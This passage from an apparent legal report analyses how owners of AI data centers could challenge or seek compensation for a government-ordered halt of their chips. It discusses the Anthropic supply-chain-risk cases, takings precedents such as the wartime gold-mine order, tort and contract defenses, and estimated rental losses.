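The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic was not an adversary and that officials had punished it for criticizing them. The officials had publicly accused the company of "arrogance" and produced the memo supporting the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, which made the supposed danger hard to believe.

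In Washington, the majority read its statute more broadly. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic's good intentions did not matter because the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned the narrower law.

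The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. By that reasoning, almost every AI software vendor can manipulate its product.

The judges also excused the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first. They concluded that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision, according to the company's petition for rehearing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If other courts follow this approach, the owner of a halted data center would have to show what it would have told officials and why that might have changed the decision.

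Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

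Both cases concern what the military buys, and the government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to close a private business. When the D.C. Circuit refused emergency relief in April, it contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war. A halt order would interfere with a company's work for all its customers, so the owner could claim a greater injury. But the government might also have much stronger evidence of danger than a four-page memo. Its position would be strongest if officials wrote down their technical reasons before issuing the order and did not publicly insult the company.

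### When the halt ends before the case

Legion dropped its case after Lutnick lifted the controls, before any ruling. It remains unsettled "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", which is how Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, described what the suit was about (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

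If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to fix. A claim for money can survive the end of a halt, but Legion wanted the court to cancel the order.

Courts make an exception when a defendant voluntarily stops the conduct but might resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't relist him for similar conduct in the future. Legion could have cited the warning that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later gave other AI companies. The government would have answered that it lifted the order because Anthropic had improved its safeguards, not to escape a ruling.

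Another exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too soon for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. Eighteen days is short enough, since courts in Washington usually consider anything under two years too short for full review.

Legion would have had more trouble with the second requirement. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked who could say the government would not do the same to "another company, like OpenAI", according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. An order against OpenAI would help Legion's case only if Legion depended on OpenAI's models too. Anthropic could have met the requirement more easily, because it releases powerful new models every few months and any of them might prompt another letter.

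A chip owner's chances in court would depend on its business. A company that trained one unusual model and then deleted it would struggle to show that it expected another halt. A cloud company that rents to dozens of AI developers could argue that one of them would eventually cause another emergency.

Long or repeated orders are easier to challenge. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the J.H. Campbell coal plant came 16 months after the original order, which the Energy Department had kept renewing.

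### How far a win reaches

A company that wins an APA case can ask the judge to vacate, or cancel, the order. Judges sometimes decline if canceling it would be too disruptive. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited an earlier case in which an appeals court left a flawed environmental decision in force because canceling it might have caused regional blackouts. Lin still vacated the Pentagon's measures, because the Pentagon had made serious errors and had shown no harm from five months without the measures. In a halt case, the government could argue that restarting a dangerous system would be at least as disruptive as a blackout.

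An injunction is narrower. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a birthright citizenship case, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably cannot block a policy for everyone in the country. They can give complete relief only to the plaintiffs before them. If Commerce ordered twenty data centers to shut down and one owner won an injunction, the other nineteen would have to stay off until their owners sued or joined a class action.

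Sometimes a judge cannot help the plaintiff without helping others. In the Court's example, ordering a neighbor to turn down loud music benefits the whole street. If officials had ordered Nvidia to disable every H100, an injunction for Nvidia would benefit all its customers. But an injunction for Legion might have restored only Legion's access, because Anthropic can turn individual accounts on and off.

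*CASA* left open whether the APA lets courts cancel an agency's order for everyone. That question matters less for export control, because ECRA exempts it from APA review. If an owner managed to win an ultra vires claim against a BIS letter, the ruling would probably free only that owner's chips.

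## Who pays for a wrongful halt

A judge who rules against a halt order can let the chips restart, but the owner has still lost income while they were off. To recover it, the owner needs a defendant it can sue for damages. The federal government is immune from such suits unless Congress has consented to them. Congress has consented to many claims over property, contracts and negligence, but with exceptions that would cover most halt orders.

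The owner's options depend on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who sues whom | Where | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order was lawful, but officials were mistaken about the danger | The owner sues the government | Court of Federal Claims | A temporary ban on use is not a taking |
| A court later finds that the statute did not allow the order | The owner sues the government | Court of Federal Claims | Officials had no authority to make the government pay |
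| The halt stopped more chips than the order required | Customers sue the operator or vendor, or the owner sues the government if its agents did it | State or federal trial court | Good-faith compliance, or official discretion |
| A company sent a halt command with no government order | The operator and customers sue that company | State or federal trial court | Contract terms, or a public emergency |

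Customers could also sue the operator in the first two cases, because they lose their service whoever made the mistake.

### When a ban on use becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, an owner has six years to claim that money in the Court of Federal Claims. The court cannot hear the claim if the owner already has a lawsuit over the same facts in another court, so an owner that first sues in a district court to restart its chips may have to finish that case before seeking compensation.

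Physical takings are the easiest to prove. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by requiring them to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. A halt order does not require the owner of Site A to admit anyone, so the owner would have a physical claim only if officials moved into the building, carried off the machines or ran their own work on them.

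Courts usually judge restrictions on use by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let a railroad build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court weighed the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The railroad lost, partly because it could still run the station profitably.

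In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court used the same test for a temporary ban. A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, and landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property, though it suggested that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

A claim for compensation over a short halt would be weak under this test. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a GPU's expected useful life as six years. The June shutdown of Fable lasted 18 days, about 0.8% of that. The government would also argue that it acted to prevent harm, and that anyone investing in AI since June 2026 has known that officials might intervene. The Supreme Court has said that owners of movable property should expect more regulation than landowners.

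The owner's best reply is that if officials idled its data center to protect everyone and the danger turned out not to exist, it would be unfair for the owner to bear the cost alone. The Supreme Court has said that compensation is meant to keep the government from making a few people bear costs that the whole public should share.

### The gold mines

The closest precedent to a halt order is a wartime order to close gold mines. In October 1942, the War Production Board told nonessential gold mines to stop digging new ore within seven days and to stop operating within 60 days. It hoped to save equipment and move miners to mines producing copper and other metals that the military needed. The order stayed in force until June 30, 1945.

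In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to mine owners for losses from a wartime order that had halted work at their mines. The government had not occupied or used the mines or taken possession of their equipment. The Court considered the order a reasonable wartime regulation and the owners' losses incidental to it.

The order had not worked well, since a "disappointingly small" number of gold miners moved to the other mines. The Court upheld it anyway because officials had made a reasoned decision. By the same logic, officials who halted Site A on good evidence would not owe compensation just because the evidence later proved wrong. The Court noted that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction.

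In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered closed during World War II. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that compensation should not depend on whether officials had raised a flag over the mines. He was referring to *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), in which the government had formally taken over a coal mine to prevent a strike and had to cover some of its losses. An order to close can cost an owner as much as a seizure, but only a seizure reliably leads to compensation.

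The government may also have to pay if it stops an owner from using property because it wants that property for itself. In the same litigation, the Court of Claims described in *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States* an earlier case in which the government had frozen silk in its owners' hands until it could requisition it. The court treated the freeze as a taking.

The silk case could create a dilemma at Site A. Reserving the chips for defense work makes a DPA order easier to defend, but it also makes the order look more like a taking. Officials who simply ordered the chips to stay off would have a weaker statutory argument but a smaller risk of having to pay compensation.

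### Property lost in an emergency

The government sometimes owes nothing even when it deliberately destroys property. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals there. It later paid for the fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), reasoning that the Army had to keep the terminals from the enemy.

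In *National Board of YMCA v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of two buildings in the Panama Canal Zone that rioters damaged after American soldiers took shelter inside. The Court reasoned that the soldiers had been defending the buildings and that the owners could not have used them during the riot anyway. If a hacker had taken over Site A, the government could similarly argue that its halt protected the owner as well as the public.

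These cases apply less clearly to a false alarm, because the dangers in Manila and Panama were real. In *TrinCo v. United States* (2013), a timber company sought payment for trees that the Forest Service had burned while fighting wildfires. The Federal Circuit, which reviews decisions of the Court of Federal Claims, let the case proceed, holding that the government can rely on necessity only if there was an actual emergency and imminent danger. An owner could cite *TrinCo* if officials destroyed its chips because of a threat that never existed.

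But an owner whose chips still work would first have to show a taking, which was easier for the timber company because its trees had burned. If Nvidia had to send firmware that permanently disabled 100,000 chips, the owner could claim their full value, or $3 billion at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. The law on such destruction is unsettled. In 2024 Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch wrote that the Supreme Court had not decided whether the government must pay for property that police have to destroy.

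An owner would have a poor claim to compensation if the FBI seized its chips under a warrant. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held a company's medicines as evidence until they expired, although nobody had accused the company of a crime. The Federal Circuit denied compensation because the government had seized the medicines to enforce criminal law.

### When the order was unlawful

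A court ruling that the order was illegal can give the government a new defense against the owner's claim for compensation. Only Congress can commit public money, so an official who acts without authority may not be able to make the government liable for a taking.

In *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, the Supreme Court doubted that the mill owners could get compensation for an unlawful seizure. This was one reason it ruled on the seizure immediately instead of leaving them to claim money later.

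The Federal Circuit took a more generous view in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). During the coronavirus pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants for not paying rent. The government defended the CDC's authority in court for months. Landlords sued for compensation in July 2021. The next month the Supreme Court indicated that the CDC lacked that authority, and the government then argued that it owed the landlords nothing because the order had been unauthorized.

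The Federal Circuit rejected that argument. It held that an official's unlawful act can still count as authorized for a takings claim if it falls within the normal scope of the official's duties. The CDC had tried in good faith to apply a law on controlling disease. Congress had not forbidden what the agency did, and had even extended the eviction ban by a month.

An official's action usually does not count as authorized if it violates an explicit limit set by Congress. The court cited a 1920 ruling about an army general who took property that only the Secretary of War had the power to take. The government owed nothing for the time before the Secretary approved the taking. In another case, a statute seemed to allow a taking only in war or a special national emergency, and neither existed.

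The reason a halt order failed in court would therefore matter:

- If BIS had stretched the word "export" in good faith, the government would probably be responsible for the order, because interpreting that word is part of BIS's job.
- If officials closed Site A's fiber links under Section 706 without a proclaimed threat of war, they would have ignored an express condition. The owner would probably get nothing.
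- An IEEPA order against American-owned chips would be a closer case. The Treasury routinely decides what counts as a foreign interest, but Congress made that interest a condition of using the Act.
- If the President had cited no statute at all, the doubts in *Youngstown* would apply directly.

Judge Timothy Dyk dissented in *Darby*. He argued that an injunction is the only remedy when officials exceed their statutory authority, and he warned that the government might owe landlords more than $50 billion. The full Federal Circuit voted 7–3 against the government's request to rehear the case. The Justice Department then let its deadline to seek Supreme Court review pass in November 2025, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), written for a landlords' association. The ruling therefore binds the Court of Federal Claims. Payment has still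 been slow. One of the landlords' lawyers told Multifamily Dive that they were continuing to discuss with the Justice Department how to calculate the losses.

*Darby* only partly helps a chip owner. The landlords in that case could claim a physical taking because the CDC made them keep people in their buildings. The owner of a data center ordered only to stay off would still have to satisfy the *Penn Central* test and overcome *Central Eureka*.

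### Negligence and the wrong building

An owner could instead claim that officials were negligent. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946 lets people sue the United States when a federal employee's negligence would make a private person liable under state law. The owner must first file a claim with the agency within two years. If the agency denies the claim or does not answer within six months, the owner can sue in federal district court.

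The Act does not cover claims based on a "discretionary function", even when an official abuses that discretion. Courts first ask whether a law or rule required the official to take a specific action. If not, they ask whether the decision was the kind that involves policy judgment. Deciding whether an AI system is dangerous enough to halt involves such judgment. The same provision also bars claims when an employee used due care in carrying out a statute or regulation that proves invalid, so a ruling against the order would not necessarily help a claimant.

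An owner would have the best chance of compensation if officials made a mistake in carrying out the order. For example, they might shut down the wrong data center after failing to confirm the site's address, a step on a mandatory checklist that they had no discretion to skip.

*Martin v. United States* (2025) involved a similar mistake. In 2017 an FBI team looking for a gang member's house near Atlanta broke into the wrong one after its leader relied on a GPS device. The Supreme Court unanimously revived the family's lawsuit but told a lower court to reconsider whether the discretionary-function exception applied, so the family could still be denied damages.

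The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims for interference with contract rights, which could cover a data center owner's loss of rental customers. In many states, a business also cannot recover financial losses caused by ordinary negligence when nothing was physically damaged. The owner would therefore have a stronger claim if agents damaged its cooling system than if they switched off the wrong machines without damaging them.

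### Compensation under Section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act has a compensation procedure that could pay an owner sooner than a lawsuit would. Under the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, the President determines just compensation and certifies the amount to Congress, which then has to appropriate the money. An owner that considers the amount too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. If the President certified $20 million, for example, an owner that disputed the amount would receive $15 million during its lawsuit.

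The compensation procedure covers only the government's "use or control" of a facility. The text giving the President a separate power to close a facility and remove its equipment does not mention compensation. Site A's owner could therefore use the procedure if federal engineers took over its network, but would have to bring an ordinary takings claim if officials only ordered the network closed, even though it might lose just as much business.

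Even compensation for use or control might not cover the losses from idle chips. The section applies to communications facilities, so the government could offer a fair rent for the cables and network switches and argue that the chips' lost income was a separate loss.

### Protection for companies that obey

A halt would also expose the operator to claims from its customers, and the vendor to claims from the operator and those customers. Their protection from these claims depends on the statute officials used to order the halt.

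Under IEEPA, a person is not liable for acts done in good faith "pursuant to and in reliance on" the Act or an instruction issued under it. The Ninth Circuit read this protection broadly in *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026). Mohammad Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States, lost his credit card account because he had not given the bank acceptable new proof of where he lived. The bank's policy was to ask Iranian citizens for such proof repeatedly, which sanctions rules did not require. The bank had also wrongly told Nia that one immigration form counted as permanent proof. The court still dismissed his discrimination claims, because the bank had designed the policy to comply with sanctions and had made its mistake in good faith.

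The *Nia* ruling would help an operator that shut down too much. If the Treasury froze one foreign customer's contract and the operator also turned off neighboring servers because it could not separate them quickly, the operator could cite *Nia* against claims by the customers using those servers. But the bank in *Nia* had Treasury guidance that supported its approach, and no such guidance is known for halting chips. Courts in Virginia also do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

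*Nia* did not involve an invalid order. A customer could argue that an order exceeding IEEPA was never issued "under" the Act, so the Act's protection for good-faith compliance does not apply. The operator would answer that Congress protected good faith so that companies would not have to judge an order's legality before obeying it.

The law can protect a company even from conflicting court orders, according to the Justice Department's *Presidential Authority to Permit the Withdrawal of Iranian Assets*. The opinion, written during the hostage crisis, concluded that the Federal Reserve Bank could release Iranian money on the President's instructions even though American creditors had obtained court orders attaching it. A data center might face a similar conflict if a customer got a state judge to order it to continue service.

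The Defense Production Act (DPA) is clearer, because Section 707 expressly protects those who comply with an order that later proves invalid. It shields them from damages and penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from compliance, and it has no good-faith requirement. But it covers only compliance. If officials told an operator to stop one model and it turned off the whole building, its customers would argue that the extra shutdown was the operator's own choice.

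Section 707 also survives when most of the DPA expires. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* confirmed this during the 2025 lapse and noted that the section lets contractors put government orders first without fear of breach-of-contract claims. An order issued after Title I had expired would raise a harder question, because a customer could argue that the government had no power to issue it. The operator would have a good reply, since the section expressly provides for invalid orders.

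ECRA has no general protection comparable to IEEPA's for companies that obey an order. A company might try to claim IEEPA's protection because BIS has cited IEEPA as an additional basis for some of its regulations, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on ECRA and one of BIS's rules. A company that obeyed a similar letter would mostly depend on its contracts for protection.

### Claims from customers

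Cloud contracts commonly excuse a provider for failures caused by government orders and other events outside its control. They often cap damages at the fees a customer has paid and exclude lost profits. A customer that lost a $10 million deal because of a halt might get only a credit against its next bill.

Even without such clauses, contract law usually excuses a company when a government order prevents it from performing. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, applies this rule to sales and leases of goods even if the order "later proves to be invalid". Renting computing time may count as a service instead, but the general law of contracts has a similar rule. That rule can require the company to make a reasonable effort to avoid the order, for example by asking for an exemption. A company would have a weaker excuse if it had welcomed the halt as a way out of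 an unprofitable contract.

The June order shows how a shutdown that goes further than the order requires could lead to disputes. Anthropic cut off American users, whom Lutnick's letter did not cover. If an American customer had sued, Anthropic would have argued that it had no practical way to obey the letter while keeping that customer's service running. That argument would have weakened if the order had lasted for months and Anthropic had never tried to verify its users.

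Customers would probably do no better by suing the government. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, so a company that had contracted to buy some of the steel cheaply got none. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it.

### Sending the bill to the government

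A company that loses a customer's lawsuit might ask the government to reimburse it. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, tried this after settling veterans' claims for $180 million. The government had written the specifications and had used the DPA to compel at least one of the companies to produce the chemical.

In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against two Agent Orange manufacturers that wanted the government to reimburse their settlement costs. The government had implicitly promised that its specifications would work, but not that it would pay for injuries to other people. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against lawsuits, but no right to repayment. Federal officials generally cannot promise to cover unlimited future costs, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to spend money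 that Congress has not appropriated.

In that case the Justice Department also argued that Section 707 protects contractors only from customers whose orders they delay or displace. If courts adopted that view, Site A's operator would still have a defense against customers who lost computing time. But Nvidia could be exposed to liability if disabling firmware stopped a hospital's machines and patients sued, because the patients would not be displaced customers.

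A vendor could reduce this risk by negotiating with the government before helping with a halt. Some laws let agencies promise in advance to cover a contractor against unusually hazardous risks. Such a promise would protect Nvidia better than an official's assurance over the phone, but preparing one during an emergency would take time.

### A halt command with no order behind it

The law gives less protection to a company that stops chips on its own initiative or at the government's informal request. IEEPA and the DPA protect people who rely on those Acts, and an official who phones a company with a request might not be invoking either one.

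If the operator stopped its own chips, customers would sue it for breach of contract, and it could cite any clause that lets it suspend service for security reasons. If Nvidia disabled someone else's chips, their owner could also claim that Nvidia had damaged its property or violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally damaging computers by sending code without authorization. The Act does not allow lawsuits over negligently designed hardware, software or firmware, so a deliberate halt would create more legal risk under it than an accidental one.

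A faulty update can still be expensive. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike for at least $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability at a much smaller amount, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass.

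A vendor that halted chips to stop an attack could invoke the defense of public necessity. In many states, a person may interfere with someone else's property if doing so reasonably seems necessary to prevent a public disaster. The defense could protect the vendor even if there turned out to be no danger, as long as it had good reason to believe there was. Courts developed the rule for emergencies such as fires, and no court is known to have applied it to AI chips.

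The owner might also blame the government for pressing the vendor to act. When the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, the companies closed hundreds of dealerships. Dealers claimed that officials had forced the closures as a condition of the rescue. In *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that such pressure could support a takings claim if it was coercive, but not if officials had merely persuaded the companies. The owner would therefore have a stronger claim if officials had threatened to withhold export licenses than if they had made a written request that expressly left the vendor free to refuse.

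### Foreign owners

The foreign owner of Site B could bring a takings claim, because the Fifth Amendment protects foreigners' property in the United States. It would normally have to show that its own country lets Americans sue its government. But courts have repeatedly refused to treat asset freezes under IEEPA as takings.

An American who rents chips to a foreign company could also lose income without compensation. In *767 Third Avenue Associates v. United States* (1995), a New York landlord lost rent after sanctions closed the offices of its Yugoslav tenants. The Federal Circuit denied the landlord's claim, partly because anyone renting to a foreign government's businesses should know that sanctions are possible.

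At Site C, the Malaysian owner would have little chance of winning compensation from the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004, the Federal Circuit refused to decide a takings claim by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that American missiles destroyed in 1998, because the court would have had to review the President's choice of an enemy target.

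The Malaysian company would probably do better to sue Nvidia in Malaysia. A judge there would not have to apply IEEPA or the DPA, so the protection those laws give companies that obey orders might not help Nvidia. If Nvidia had sold the chips directly, it could rely on a contract that required disputes to go to an American court. But chips often pass through server makers and distributors, so the owner may never have signed a contract with Nvidia.

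### What Site A would lose

Suppose Site A rents out all 100,000 of its H100s and a mistaken order keeps them off for 18 days. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October: $2.74 from an index of actual transactions and $3.53 as the median advertised rate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rent for the newer B300 much higher, at $10.85 an hour on November 28.

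| Price per chip-hour | Loss per hour | Loss per day | Loss over 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions: $2.74 | $274,000 | $6.6 million | $118.4 million |
| H100, advertised: $3.53 | $353,000 | $8.5 million | $152.5 million |
| B300, implied: $10.85 | $1.09 million | $26.0 million | $468.7 million |

A court would probably prefer the prices that Site A's customers paid. Those could differ from both H100 figures, because large customers often get discounts for signing long contracts and others pay more for short rentals. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand H100 price to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

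The owner would have to subtract from its claimed losses what it saved while the chips were off. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, 70 megawatts of power for 18 days would cost about $2.4 million. The owner would also have to prove that the chips would otherwise have been running. In the gold mine litigation, the Court of Claims dismissed three companies' claims because they had not shown that they could have kept mining without the order.

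An owner that trains its own models loses no rent but may lose work. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a sudden shutdown might destroy only the last few hours of work. Three hours on all 100,000 chips would be worth $822,000 at the H100 transaction price. If the shutdown corrupted the saved files and the owner had to repeat 30 days of training, the chip time would be worth $197.3 million, and a competitor might release its model first.

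Customers could lose more than the owner. If they earn a dollar of profit for each dollar they spend on computing, an 18-day halt would cost them another $118.4 million.

| Route | Lost rent | Ruined training run | Customers' lost business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings claim, chips simply kept off | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Takings claim, government uses the chips | Fair market rent | Doubtful | Nothing |
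| Negligence claim against the government | Usually blocked | Possible if agents broke a mandatory rule and damaged equipment | Usually blocked |
| Section 706(e) | Fair rent for communications equipment the government controls | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| DPA rated order for all the chips | The contract price | Only if the contract covers it | Nothing |
| Customer's claim against an operator that obeyed | A refund or credit | Usually blocked | Usually blocked |
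| Claim against a vendor that acted without an order | Possible | Possible | Possible, but contracts often exclude it |

Courts generally measure compensation for a taking by the market value of the property or its use. The Federal Circuit noted in *Darby* that landowners whose land the government took for military use in the First World War could not recover the resulting loss of their business. A takings claim might therefore cover the value of 18 days of computing but not losses from a delayed product.

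Insurance may not cover a company's losses from a wrongful halt. Business-interruption policies commonly require physical damage, and many exclude losses from government orders. A company that wants protection would have to check its policy before an emergency, since an insurer is unlikely to add coverage while officials are considering a halt.

Congress could choose to compensate the owner even if no court required it. During the pandemic eviction moratorium, it appropriated $46.55 billion in rental assistance, much of it ultimately meant for landlords. Members of Congress introduced bills to help the gold mine owners from 1943 onward, but the only one to pass, in 1952, merely let them sue despite the expired deadline. They lost in the Supreme Court in 1958.
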